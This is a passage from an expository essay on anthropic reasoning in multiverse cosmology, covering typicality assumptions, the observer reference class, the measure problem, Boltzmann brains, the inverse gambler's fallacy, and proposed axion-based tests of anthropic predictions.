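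This is a good argument for betting with the majority when you can see what the majority is. In a multiverse we can't see that, so the proportions have to come from the theory we are trying to test. Smolin raises a related difficulty in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, which is that unless the principle is more secure than the rest of the argument, a failed prediction may show only that the principle is unreliable.

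### Weinstein's two readings

Weinstein traces the need for typicality to an ambiguity in Carter's wording. Carter wrote that what we can expect to observe is restricted by the conditions necessary for "our presence as observers". The phrase could mean *our* presence, or the presence of observers in general.

On the narrow reading of the principle, we can observe only a universe that contains us, which excludes one with Earth-like planets and DNA but no humans. On the broad reading, we can observe any universe that contains observers, however strange they are. Weinstein accepts that the principle is true on both readings. But the broad reading allows many kinds of universe and gives no reason to expect one more than another, so it yields no prediction unless we also assume that we are typical.

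Weinstein illustrates the problem with an imaginary "Googolverse", an infinite ensemble containing 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) different sorts of universe. Only 10⁵ sorts support observers, nearly all of whom are Aliens, and just 17 sorts support Humans. He says 0.1 per cent of the universes with observers support Humans. (He presumably weights each sort by how common it is, since 17 out of 100,000 is only 0.017 per cent.) Our own parameter values are unusual in the whole ensemble but quite ordinary among the 17 sorts that support Humans.

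| Comparison class | Sorts of universe | Are our values typical? |
|---|---|---|
| All universes | 10¹⁰⁰ | No |
| Universes with observers | 10⁵ | No |
| Universes with Humans | 17 | Yes |

People who agree about the Googolverse theory and the data will conclude that the theory fails to explain what we see if they compare us with all observers, but that it succeeds if they compare us with Humans. Weinstein adds that an atypical result counts only against the combination of the theory and the typicality assumption, so one could keep the theory and give up the assumption.

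Weinstein prefers the narrow reading. To correct for a selection effect, statisticians describe the selection in as much detail as they can, so he thinks we should take account of everything we know about our universe, including its value of Λ. There is then no larger group for us to be typical of. But any theory that gives our universe some probability, however small, then predicts with certainty that we will observe what we do. He accepts that such a prediction doesn't confirm the theory, and asks why anyone expected to reason inductively from a single data point. On this view, we should use the schema only to restrict the parameters.

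### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argue against the typicality assumption in *Are We Typical?*. Suppose that one theory of how life develops implies that intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber us, while a rival theory implies that Jupiter is lifeless. If the first theory is true, humans are not typical of intelligent beings in the solar system. Hartle and Srednicki think it would be absurd to reject the first theory for that reason, without looking at Jupiter.

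They locate the mistake in one factor. Let H be the known number of humans and J the number of Jovians. Our data include H but not J, so the probability of our data on a theory T is the sum, over every possible J, of

P(H, J | T).

Someone who assumes typicality instead adds up

H/(H + J) × P(H, J | T).

The extra factor is the chance that an intelligent being picked at random from the solar system would be human. If there are 999 Jovians for every human, this factor divides the theory's probability by 1,000. Hartle and Srednicki object that nobody has picked us at random, and they call calculating as if someone had the "selection fallacy". If each person who noticed being human were a random draw, Hartle and Srednicki could together square the factor and get evidence a thousand times stronger, which is plainly wrong.

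They also give the example of the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who reasoned in 1698 that the Earth is one planet among others, so the others probably have plants and inhabitants much like ours, and some liquid that serves the same purpose as water. He wrongly assumed that the Earth is typical.

Hartle and Srednicki allow people to give a higher prior probability to theories that make us typical, but they want this preference to be explicit, because no data support it.

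### What happens without typicality

A simple model shows what their own approach implies. A universe goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue, and every cycle has the same chance of containing an observer. (The colours could stand for two temperatures of the cosmic background radiation.) All the cycles are red under one theory, but only some are under the other. We know that we exist and that our cycle is red.

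Without assuming typicality, we know only that at least one red cycle contains an observer. If p is the chance of an observer in each cycle and R is the number of red cycles, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ.

Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and the second theory makes ten of them red:

| Chance of an observer in each cycle | Probability if all are red | Probability if ten are red | Support for "all red" |
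|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 to 1 |
| One in two | Almost 1 | 0.999 | Almost none |

If we assume instead that we are typical of all the observers, seeing red favours the first theory by 100 to 1 in both rows.

The lower row causes the trouble, because a huge multiverse resembles it. Hartle and Srednicki accept that if two theories both make it certain that our data exist somewhere, those data are not evidence for one over the other. Bostrom considers this unacceptable. In *Anthropic Principles* he imagines two theories of a vast universe, one giving the background radiation a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and the other 3.1. On both theories, random fluctuations make every possible observation happen somewhere, including a mistaken reading of 2.7. On Hartle and Srednicki's view, our actual measurement of 2.7 would therefore be no evidence for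 the first theory.

*Typicality Defended* (Page 2007) argues that this approach uses the wrong probabilities. "Our data exist somewhere" is a weaker statement than "we observe these data". Suppose a universe is certain to contain one region where observers see D₁ and 999 regions where they see D₂. D₁ and D₂ each exist with probability 1. But nobody observes both, so the probabilities of *observing* them must add up to 1. If all the regions count equally, those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999.

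Page agrees that no physical process picked us at random, but thinks it legitimate to calculate as if one had. Otherwise the theory that everything possible exists would be very hard to beat, because it is simple and makes any data we might collect certain to exist. Page also accepts that a theory that makes us atypical can still be the best if it is simple enough to make up for the low probability it gives our data.

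*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) extends the point to ordinary experiments. If many laboratories in a vast universe run the same test, a few will get badly misleading results by chance. Physicists who trust their own result assume that their laboratory isn't one of those few. Hartle and Srednicki later agreed that every laboratory experiment involves some assumption of this kind. The remaining disagreement is about which group of observers we should assume we are typical of.

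### Which observers count?

Bostrom's version of the typicality assumption, the *self-sampling assumption*, is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you compare yourself with. His initial statement of the assumption doesn't specify this group.

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, acknowledge the usual complaint that any choice of reference class is arbitrary, such as whether to include chimpanzees. They answer that the ideal class contains exactly those observers who have the same information as we do. These observers cannot tell which of them they are, so none has a reason to expect anything different from the others. An infinite multiverse contains infinitely many of them. In practice nobody can calculate with so much information, so Garriga and Vilenkin use wider classes.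 They recommend assuming that we are typical of any class we belong to, unless we have evidence to the contrary.

Their own example shows that the betting argument doesn't settle which class to use. In it, there are equal numbers of large civilisations, with nine million people each, and small ones, with one million each. Nobody knows the size of their own civilisation, but every civilisation has one astronomer who is about to find out. Half of all astronomers live in large civilisations, so an astronomer should give "large" a probability of 50 per cent. Nine-tenths of ordinary citizens live in large ones, so a citizen should give it 90 per cent. Each group does best by betting according to its own probability. Physicists who want to predict Λ must similarly decide whether to count civilisations or individuals, although the choice matters only if Λ is related to the size of civilisations.

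Garriga and Vilenkin can avoid the absurd conclusion about Jupiter only by adding the *self-indication assumption*. It makes a theory more probable in proportion to the number of observers the theory implies, like the rule used earlier for a single run of the dial. This multiplies the relative probability of the Jovian theory by 1,000, and learning that we are human then divides it by 1,000. Garriga and Vilenkin admit that the assumption is controversial.

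A simpler solution is to compare ourselves only with observers who share our data. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) discusses a scheme like this, in which we can't infer anything about Jovians from our own existence because we know that we aren't Jovians. Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, proposes a slightly looser rule that includes exactly those observers we could be, given what we know. For example, prisoners in a dungeon who have different memories can each still treat every cell as equally likely, as long as none of those memories reveals which cell they are in.

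Neither solution as it stands helps explain Λ, because we have already measured it. Everyone who shares our data finds the same value, so we can't credit the theory with predicting it. To explain Λ, Garriga and Vilenkin set that measurement aside and compare us with observers who agree with us about the other constants but may find a different Λ. Friederich accepts that a step like this is necessary, and thinks there is probably no single best way to decide what to set aside.

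This seems to me the weakest point in the case for typicality. The uncontroversial version compares us only with observers who share our evidence, but the argument about Λ requires comparing us with observers whose evidence differs. Ignoring one number, the value of Λ, is a much smaller step than ignoring that we are human. But observers in a universe with a hundred times our Λ would also see a very different sky, so it is unclear how much else we must ignore.

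The choice also affects the numbers. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that astronomers in the mid-1990s already knew that the vacuum density was at most about 4ρ₀, where ρ₀ is the density of matter. The expected distribution is roughly flat in that narrow range, which gives a 95 per cent chance of a density above 0.2ρ₀. The measured value of 2.3ρ₀ fits this forecast well. However, observer selection contributes little to the forecast, because the astronomical limit had already excluded the values at which galaxies become scarce.

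### Azhar's dark-matter model

Weinstein hoped that using enough of our data would make typicality unnecessary. In *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology*, Azhar (2014) tests this idea on dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity helps to hold galaxies together. Nobody knows whether it consists of one kind of particle or several. Azhar considers a multiverse in which the amount of each kind varies, takes the total from observation, and asks how it divides among the kinds.

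With two kinds, Azhar assumes that the probability of any division is proportional to (ρ₁ρ₂)ᵝ, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two densities and β is greater than 1. An even split is then the most probable. If the first kind makes up a fraction s of the total, the probability relative to an even split is

[4s(1 − s)]ᵝ.

Setting β to 2, for illustration, gives these values:

| Share of the first kind | Probability relative to an even split |
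|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.0016 |

If we assume that we see the most probable outcome, we predict two kinds of dark matter in equal amounts, but we can predict that one kind dominates if we allow that we may be very atypical. In Azhar's example, the quantity in square brackets is only 0.01, and one kind then makes up 99.75 per cent of the total. With ten kinds and the same degree of atypicality, one kind makes up about 55 per cent and the other nine about 5 per cent each.

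The model is deliberately simple, and an extremely uneven split requires us to be extremely atypical. The model still counts against Weinstein's hope, because its prediction depends on typicality even after we use the measured total. Azhar concedes that one number is far from a full description of us. But adding more numbers may not help, since we can't tell which observers a list of cosmological parameters picks out.

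Agreement with observation may not justify the probabilities either. According to *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), different combinations of assumptions about typicality and about which data to use can lead to the same prediction, so if it came true, we would not know which combination to credit. Assuming typicality also doesn't always give our observations the highest probability. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) concludes that we may be typical but have no good reason to assert it.

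### Can we test typicality?

Azhar supports a proposal that Srednicki and Hartle made in *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009). If a universe contains many copies of our data, a physical theory cannot determine which copy is us. They therefore add a "xerographic distribution", which assigns each copy a probability of being us. A uniform distribution represents the assumption that we are typical, and other distributions represent various ways we could be atypical. Physicists would then test each pairing of a theory with a distribution and keep the pairs that successfully predict new data.

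Friederich doubts that anyone can test a xerographic distribution. A coin has a real bias that repeated tosses reveal, but there is no corresponding fact about how likely you were to be one observer rather than another. Suppose that 90 prisoners are in blue cells and 10 in red ones, and one of them learns that her cell is blue. Under Srednicki and Hartle's scheme, she may still give some credence to the uniform distribution over all 100 cells. Yet that distribution gives her a 10 per cent chance of being in a red cell, though she knows she is not in one. She should instead assign a probability of 1/90 to each blue cell and zero to each red one.

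Friederich seems right that typicality is a starting point for reasoning rather than a hypothesis like the bias of a coin. But Srednicki and Hartle's proposal usefully makes the assumption explicit. A physicist who reports that a theory gives our Λ a probability of 10 per cent should also report which observers the calculation treats as equally likely.

### Why infinite sets have no fixed proportions

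So far, "most observers" has had a clear meaning. But in an infinite group, unlike a finite one, the proportion with some feature can depend on the order in which we count the observers.

Half of the whole numbers seem to be even. If we count 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on, the share of even numbers does approach one half. But we can also list one odd number followed by two even ones:

1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12, …

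This list also includes every whole number exactly once, yet the share of even numbers approaches two-thirds. We could make that share approach any fraction by taking more or fewer even numbers at each step.

Aguirre describes the same problem with an infinite box of red and blue marbles. We would like to grab a handful at random, but it isn't clear what that would mean for universes. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many universes of every kind it can produce, with infinitely many observers who measure each habitable value of Λ. The *measure problem* is the lack of an agreed rule, called a measure, for comparing these infinite numbers.

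### Two cut-offs

A common approach is to count everything that happens before some cut-off time, work out the proportions, and see what they approach as the cut-off gets later. Vilenkin explains why the answer depends on how we define the cut-off. An inflating universe grows exponentially, so most of the events counted always lie close to the cut-off, and a different definition changes which events we include.

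General relativity has no single time for the whole universe, so physicists have to choose one. *Proper time* is the time that clocks carried along by the expansion of space would show. *Scale-factor time* measures how much the space around each clock has expanded. Both seem reasonable, and the count eventually includes every event with either one.

We live 13.8 billion years after our big bang. Suppose that a universe like ours contains equally many observers at that age and at 13.0 billion years. Observers at 13.0 billion years can appear before the cut-off even if their universe begins later, when inflation has produced more universes.

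With proper time, the younger group's universe can begin 0.8 billion years later. Vilenkin says that inflating space may double in size every 10⁻³⁷ seconds, which multiplies its volume by eight each time. The younger group then outnumbers the older by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 2 × 10⁵³. With scale-factor time, the younger group is larger by a factor of only about 1.06³, or 1.2, because a universe like ours expands by about 6 per cent between those two ages.

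The enormous factor for proper time leads to the *youngness paradox*. Nearly all observers would live in universes about as young as a universe with observers can be, so we should expect to see a much younger and hotter universe than we do. In the extreme case, most observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by freak fluctuations soon after their big bang. Physicists have rejected the simple proper-time cut-off for this reason. Vilenkin reports that the scale-factor cut-off was still a candidate in 2011.

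### Boltzmann brains

A measure can also give too much weight to late times. Janssen explains that after the stars have burned out and the black holes have evaporated, a universe with a positive Λ keeps expanding and has a tiny but nonzero temperature. Given enough time, random fluctuations will produce almost anything, including a brain with all your memories. Such "Boltzmann brains" would usually vanish almost at once, but in an endless future there is no limit to their number, whereas only about 120 billion humans have lived so far.

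If most observers with our data are Boltzmann brains, typicality implies that we probably are too. Srednicki and Hartle point out that we should then expect our next observations to be disordered, which they aren't. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* adds that our orderly surroundings don't fully solve the problem, because even among observers with exactly our data, most in a randomly fluctuating universe would have a past quite unlike the one they remember. We would then have no reason to trust our records of past experiments, including the ones that led us to the theory.

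Most physicists therefore want a measure in which ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains. Srednicki and Hartle would rather keep the theory and assume that we are atypical, giving weight only to observers close enough to a big bang. This restores ordinary predictions, but it also shows how much freedom the xerographic distribution allows.

These two tests rule out some measures but do not select one. A slight change to the scale-factor cut-off's definition of time brings back the youngness paradox in one direction and leads to Boltzmann brains in the other. Physicists have proposed dozens of measures, and Vilenkin thinks it unlikely that discarding the bad ones will leave just one. He suspects that our understanding of inflation is missing something important. In 2026 Janssen still described the measure problem as unsolved.

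Vilenkin considers predictions of Λ fairly safe because he finds them "not very sensitive to the choice of measure". This is true on the scale of the 120 orders of magnitude that separate Λ from naive estimates, but much less convincing when we ask whether our value is typical. In simulations by Barnes and colleagues, our Λ looked either unusual or quite ordinary, depending only on the weighting.

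### The schema without an agreed measure

The schema's conclusion, that our parameters lie in the permitted range Δ, doesn't require a measure. If every universe with observers has parameters in Δ, then ours does, however we count the other universes.

Bostrom's work on freak observers raises a problem for this link between parameter values and habitability. In a large enough ensemble, a few observers will appear by chance even in universes that could never form a galaxy, so it isn't strictly true that all observers live where the parameters lie in Δ. We can fix this by counting only observers who evolved in the ordinary way and adding the premise that we are among them. Alternatively, we can say that *almost all* observers live in universes with parameters in Δ, but in an infinite ensemble "almost all" has no definite meaning without a measure.

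Any probability within Δ needs at least two more premises:

(SpecPhys ∧ Multiverse ∧ Anthropic ∧ Measure ∧ Typicality) → a probability for each part of Δ.

Measure states how to compare infinite numbers of universes and observers, and Typicality states which observers we should treat as equally likely to be us. Srednicki and Hartle stress that finding the right measure would only give "uniform" a definite meaning, and we would still have to choose between typicality assumptions.

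Even without an agreed measure, physicists can calculate what each candidate measure implies, as long as they report that the result depends on the measure chosen. They can't say without qualification that the multiverse makes our value of Λ probable or improbable.

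## Can observations count for or against the premises?

Suppose astronomers measure a fundamental parameter and find it in its permitted range, Δ, as the strong anthropic argument implies. Koberinski and colleagues object that counting this measurement as evidence for SpecPhys and Multiverse commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is to infer P from "if P then Q" and Q. For example, a train that leaves at nine on a clear line will reach York by eleven, but we can't infer from a train's arrival by eleven that it left at nine, because it may have left at eight.

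### When a true consequence is evidence

The train's arrival doesn't prove that it left at nine, but it may make this more probable. Scientists rely on such support all the time. If a hypothesis H implies a result E, Bayes's theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E).

Observing E therefore raises the probability of H, unless E was already certain or H was already ruled out. The rise is large only when E would be improbable if H were false.

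The physicist from the earlier example gave a probability of 0.2 to all the premises being true. Suppose she thinks that if they are not all true, the parameter has a 25 per cent chance of lying in Δ. Her total probability of finding it there is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so finding it there raises her confidence in the premises from 0.2 to 0.5. If she instead puts that chance at 99 per cent, her confidence rises only to 0.202.

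Koberinski and colleagues hold that there is no positive evidence for a multiverse until physicists have explored the competing mechanisms and ruled them out. By Bayes's theorem, however, a result can support a multiverse without ruling out the competitors, as long as it is less probable under them than under a multiverse. But nobody can say how probable a result is under mechanisms that nobody has thought of, so a figure like 25 per cent is largely a guess.

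Our own existence causes a more serious difficulty. The assumed link between parameter values and habitability implies that any universe with observers has parameter values in Δ, whether it is the only universe or one of many. Given that we exist, our universe's values were certain to lie in Δ on either hypothesis, so finding them there supports neither. If anything favours many universes, it must be the fact that habitable conditions exist at all.

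### "Some universe" and "this universe"

We can compare the hypothesis that there is one universe with a randomly set dial to the hypothesis that there are very many universes, each with its own randomly set dial.

As before, a single universe has a 0.021 probability of being habitable, while a large ensemble almost certainly contains a habitable universe. If we assume that habitable universes always produce observers, the observation that some universe has observers favours the ensemble by 1/0.021, or about 48 to 1. Someone who gave the ensemble a probability of 10 per cent beforehand should now give it 84 per cent.

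But we seem to know more specifically that *this* universe has observers. The other dials don't influence ours, so the probability that ours permits observers is 0.021 on both hypotheses, and knowing that it has observers favours neither.

Hacking used the point against multiverse arguments in 1987. In the original version of his gambler example, the gambler walks into the room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. This is a mistake, which Hacking called the inverse gambler's fallacy, because the roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many came before it. He made an exception for an ensemble that contains every possible universe, since a universe like ours would then be certain to exist. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom finds the exception hard to defend, because a long enough series of random universes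 makes one like ours almost certain too.

In 2000, Roger White extended the objection to every kind of multiverse. He accepts that "some universe has observers" would be evidence for many universes if it were all we knew. But we also know that this universe has observers, which is more specific, and we shouldn't replace specific evidence with something vaguer. In White's example, he wonders why he feels sick, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. The fact that *somebody* feels sick might slightly support this suggestion, but not once White knows that he is the one who feels sick.

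Friederich explains that the fallacy concerns independent outcomes, which neither influence one another nor share a cause. In *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Goff thinks that the fallacy also affects inflation-based arguments for a multiverse. It shouldn't affect evidence for inflation that has nothing to do with life, such as the temperature variations in the CMB.

### How did we come to observe this universe?

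Three philosophers replied to Hacking in 1988 that this story lacks a selection effect. Bostrom's version adds one by making the gambler wait outside until someone rolls a double six. Being let in then favours 100 rolls over a single roll by about 34 to 1. Bradley (2009) likewise argues in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that the inference depends on the procedure that selects a universe for observation, and that the evidence still supports many universes once we account for this procedure.

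Bostrom compares several procedures by imagining an angel who learns about creation from a messenger. If the messenger visits a universe at random and finds observers there, the angel learns nothing about how many universes exist. This matches White's calculation, in which the probability is 0.021 either way. If the messenger searches for a universe with observers and finds one, the angel has evidence for many universes, unless God had intended all along to create observers. Bostrom thinks our situation resembles the search, because nobody observes a universe without observers.

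One weakness in the comparison is that the gambler existed before the roll and would have seen a double six whenever it came up, whereas we did not exist beforehand, ready to observe a habitable universe whenever one appeared. White's later version of the objection (2003) relies on similar reasoning. It holds that other universes are evidence for me only if they make it more likely that *I* would observe a habitable one.

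In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2021), Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell find a gap in White's original calculation. White named our universe α and took the physical chance that α is habitable as the probability we should assign to "α is habitable". The chance and the probability can differ if we don't know which universe the name refers to.

To put their example in terms of the dial, suppose there are either one or two universes, labelled One and Two on the outside, where nobody inside can see the labels. Let β name Universe One if it is habitable or is the only universe, and Universe Two otherwise. Whichever universe β turns out to be, its dial had a 0.021 chance of allowing observers. But the probability of "β is habitable" is 0.021 if there is one universe and 1 − 0.979² ≈ 0.042 if there are two, so learning that β is habitable favours two universes over one by almost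 2 to 1.

The name "our universe" may work similarly, because only inhabitants can use it. Isaacs and colleagues say that the right probability is hard to determine, without claiming that the name works exactly like β. That difficulty is enough to show that White's conclusion doesn't follow from the physical chances alone.

### How much support do observers give?

Isaacs and colleagues then apply three leading rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world: the self-sampling assumption, the self-indication assumption and compartmentalised conditionalisation. Under the third, you compare theories by how probable each makes it that *somebody* has exactly your evidence. All three rules imply that life in our universe supports a multiverse, at least in an idealised setting. Isaacs and colleagues also prove that any rule satisfying a few conditions they consider reasonable has the same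 implication.

The rules disagree about how strong the support is. In the dial example, with equally many observers in each habitable universe, two of them give these results:

| Number of universes | Chance that at least one is habitable | Support over one universe (self-sampling) | Support over one universe (self-indication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 88% | 42 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
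| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 48 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 48 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

Under self-sampling, the support levels off once a habitable universe is almost certain. Bostrom also concludes that the existence of observers favours theories that make some habitable universe likely, but doesn't favour a million such universes over a thousand. Under self-indication, the support depends only on the number of universes. The rarity of habitable settings adds nothing, because the support would be just as strong if every setting of the dial were habitable.

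Reasoning from what *somebody* observes can also produce extreme results. Isaacs and colleagues compare one universe with 10¹⁰⁰ universes and give the hypothesis of many universes a prior probability of one in a million. Suppose you read a 410-page book of random letters. The probability that anybody anywhere reads that exact text is tiny, but it is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times greater if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes. The odds in favour of many universes rise to about 10⁹⁴ to 1. Reading an ordinary history of the Napoleonic wars has much the same effect. Critics could reasonably take this as a sign that the method is flawed, since it makes the physics of habitability almost irrelevant.

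White's objection therefore isn't decisive, but the figure of 48 to 1 isn't secure either. White assumes that we could have existed only in one particular universe, however its dial is set, while the replies assume that we would have existed wherever conditions allowed, and physics doesn't determine which assumption is right.

### Other hypotheses that predict observers

Even on the replies' reasoning, the ensemble beats only the hypothesis of a single universe with a random dial. Suppose there is also a chance that an undiscovered law fixes every dial at 50. With some invented starting probabilities, the two ways of describing our evidence give these results:

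| Hypothesis | Before the evidence | Given "some universe has observers" | Given "this universe has observers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universe with a random dial | 90% | 16% | 27% |
| A large ensemble with random dials | 5% | 42% | 1.5% |
| A law that fixes the dial at 50 | 5% | 42% | 71.5% |

The existence of observers supports the law at least as much as it supports the ensemble, so we can't use it to decide which of them to believe. In the same way, it would support the hypothesis of a designer who wanted observers.

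The evidence also does not favour one source of universes over another. In *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, Baxter (2026) argues that rare life supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but accepts that it could similarly support a cyclic cosmology or an infinite space. Baxter adds that the many histories must differ in whatever makes life rare. If life is rare because of the constants, quantum branches that all have the same constants don't make it more likely. The existence of observers may therefore support Multiverse, but it gives little reason to choose string theory as SpecPhys.

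### The problem of old evidence

We have always known that observers exist, which raises a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980. If we are already certain of some evidence E, then P(E) is 1, and Bayes's theorem gives P(H | E) = P(H) for any hypothesis H. Nothing we already know could then support a new theory. But scientists do use old evidence. Astronomers knew about an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein published general relativity, and physicists still counted it in the theory's favour.

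Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, recommends using the probabilities as they stood before the evidence existed. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it then lands heads three times. The three heads are now certain, but a fair coin had a 1 in 8 chance of producing them. The probability that the coin is fair should therefore drop from 1/2 to 1/9.

Our existence can be evidence in the same sense. Whitmire cites an example from the philosopher Cory Juhl, in which our existence counts against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago.

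For the multiverse, the relevant probabilities would have to be assigned without using the fact that observers exist. Nobody has ever been unaware of that fact, so Isaacs and colleagues interpret these probabilities as measures of how strongly evidence supports a theory, not as opinions that someone once held.

Carter argued in 1983 that we can't infer from life on Earth how easily life begins, because we had to find ourselves on a planet where it did. Whitmire replies that Earth was a typical planet of its kind before life began, so life was almost certain to appear on it if life begins easily, and had less than a 1 in 10 chance if it doesn't. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, life's appearance on Earth raises the probability that life begins easily to above 0.91.

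This seems too quick. We are discussing Earth because we live on it, and if there are enough planets, somebody will live on one however rarely life begins. Whitmire's remedy settles when to assess the probabilities, but not whether to assess them for "this planet" or for "some planet", the question that divides White from his critics.

A related objection is that we could not have observed a lifeless universe, so a habitable one needs no explanation. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen answers with a lottery. You must draw one of 1,048,576 straws, and someone will instantly kill you unless you draw the shortest. If you draw it, you should suspect that someone rigged the draw, even though you could not have observed any other result. If you had given rigging a probability of one in a thousand before the draw, the odds in its favour would now be about 1,000 to 1.

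In this story, unlike in our own case, you exist before the draw. Bostrom therefore changes the story so that a machine draws the straw, and someone who has never been conscious wakes up only if the straw is the shortest. He still thinks this person should be surprised, but finds the case less clear.

### What would a value outside the range refute?

Koberinski and colleagues think that finding a parameter *outside* Δ would be informative. Since we can hardly deny that we exist, they would count the result against the conjunction of SpecPhys and Multiverse. This inference is valid if the schema is true, because a false conclusion would mean that the premises can't all be true. But such a result might give us a better reason to reject the schema.

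Suppose astronomers had measured a vacuum density a million times greater than ρ₀, the present average density of matter. By Weinberg's calculation, a region could then have collapsed only if it was about 10 per cent denser than average when the first atoms formed. With density variations like ours, practically no regions would have been that dense, so practically no galaxies would have formed. Since the astronomers would be in a galaxy themselves, they would conclude that the measurement was wrong or that galaxies can form in a way the calculation left out.

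Neither conclusion concerns other universes. Weinberg's calculation uses general relativity and the observed density variations, so it applies to our universe whether or not others exist. If a universe with observers has parameters outside Δ, then Δ is wrong as a limit on the parameters that allow observers. The same was true of the argument from well-supported physics, and adding the multiverse premise doesn't change it.

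The result could be evidence about SpecPhys in two situations. In the first, the bridge depends on the speculative theory, for example because the theory links Λ to the strength of the density variations. Physicists would then have to decide whether the theory or their calculation is wrong.

The other is that the theory restricts the parameter independently of observers. If a theory implies that no dial ever goes above 45, and ours reads 50, the theory is false. But this is an ordinary refutation that doesn't depend on the existence of observers.

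Most proposed tests therefore look for a value *inside* the permitted range that is very improbable for a typical observer. The 0.5 per cent chance that Sorini and colleagues calculated for our Λ is an example. These tests need a prior distribution and a typicality assumption, so a failed test may count against either of those instead of SpecPhys or Multiverse.

### An axion that is not the dark matter

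In *Falsifying Anthropics*, Kaloper and Westphal (2024) propose a test that uses axions, hypothetical particles that can be extremely light. String theory appears to predict many kinds. Each kind has a field, and if the field starts away from its lowest-energy value, it later oscillates and behaves like dark matter. For a given axion mass, the amount of dark matter is roughly proportional to the square of the field's initial displacement from that value.

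During inflation, quantum fluctuations push a very light field around at random, so its displacement is typically about as large as it can be. A sufficiently heavy axion of this kind would then produce far too much dark matter for a universe like ours. Kaloper and Westphal argue that we could find ourselves only in an unusual region where the displacement happened to be small. The test requires four discoveries:

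1. A satellite such as the planned LiteBIRD finds traces of gravitational waves in the CMB, which would show that inflation took place at very high energy.
2. Observations of black holes reveal an axion with a mass above about 10⁻¹⁹ electronvolts. (Such axions can gather around a spinning black hole and drain its energy, a process called superradiance.)
3. The axion's other properties imply that a typical displacement would produce too much dark matter.
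4. Experiments show that the dark matter is something other than an ultralight field.

The need for observers explains why the displacement isn't too large, but not why it should be far smaller than necessary. If the axion contributes almost nothing to the dark matter, our region is much more unusual than anthropic selection requires.

If all displacements are equally common up to the largest that observers can tolerate, the chance that the axion supplies no more than a fraction x of the largest tolerable amount is √x. This chance is 10 per cent for one-hundredth of that amount and 1 per cent for one ten-thousandth.

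Kaloper and Westphal's claim that these discoveries would amount to "effectively falsifying anthropics" is too broad. An axion that supplies very little dark matter is still within its permitted range, so the schema's conclusion would remain true. The discoveries would count against the claim that anthropic selection from a spread of displacements, together with typicality, accounts for the amount of axion dark matter, but there might still be many universes.

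The test also assumes what Kaloper and Westphal call a minimal framework, which includes general relativity, ordinary quantum field theory and simple inflation. In that framework, fluctuations in the axion field would also leave a particular pattern in the CMB, and observations already tightly limit how strong that pattern can be. More complicated models may avoid this conflict. Kaloper and Westphal accept the added complexity because their main aim is to show that an anthropic prediction can fail.

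### Dark energy from a negative Λ and an axion

Axions can also be much lighter, in which case they may contribute to dark energy, the general name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Since vacua with negative Λ are easier to find in string theory, some physicists suggest that Λ is negative, and that an axion field adds enough positive energy to outweigh it for a while. The total is

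V = m²f²(1 + cos(φ/f)) + ρ_Λ,

where φ is the field, m is its mass, f sets the distance over which its energy changes, and ρ_Λ is the negative vacuum density. The field starts near the top of a hill of height 2m²f² and slowly rolls down. Dark energy then weakens, and the universe eventually collapses.

Cosmologists measure such changes with w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, in units where the speed of light is one. A positive constant Λ always has w = −1. If an axion is rolling down the hill, w is greater than −1 as long as the total energy remains positive.

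In *Why w ≠ -1?*, Murai and Takahashi (2025) ask what observers should find in such an ensemble. They assume flat priors for ρ_Λ, for the field's starting position and for the logarithm of its mass. A heavy axion has to start extremely close to the top, or it rolls down too soon. A very light one has too little energy to outweigh a negative Λ of any significant size. With f near the Planck scale, the most likely masses are tens of times the present expansion rate, in suitable units. The most likely value of w today is close to −1, but a difference of about 0.1 from −1 is also quite probable.

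This depends on the added condition that observers see an acceleration that began after matter dominated and still continues. Without it, the prior gives no lower limit on the mass, and the total probability becomes infinite. The condition also assumes part of what one might want to explain. Matter thins out as the universe expands and dark energy hardly changes, so it is puzzling that we live when their densities are similar (the coincidence problem).

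In *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, Zhiqi Huang objects that Murai and Takahashi's condition assumes the coincidence. Huang uses the same ingredients but weights each universe by the length of its habitable period, which begins when clumps large enough to form galaxies collapse and ends when V drops below zero. Huang picks a random moment in that period. The chance that matter makes up between 10 and 90 per cent of the total energy at that moment is 43 per cent if the logarithm of the axion's mass has a flat prior, and 39 per cent if the mass itself does. Other ways of defining the end of the period give figures from 31 to 48 per cent.

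Matter makes up about 30 per cent of our universe, so the model makes the coincidence unsurprising. But the range of 10 to 90 per cent is generous, and Huang keeps all parameters outside the dark-energy model fixed. The result also provides little support for Multiverse, because a single universe with randomly chosen values could give a similar probability if we apply the same weighting to possible universes.

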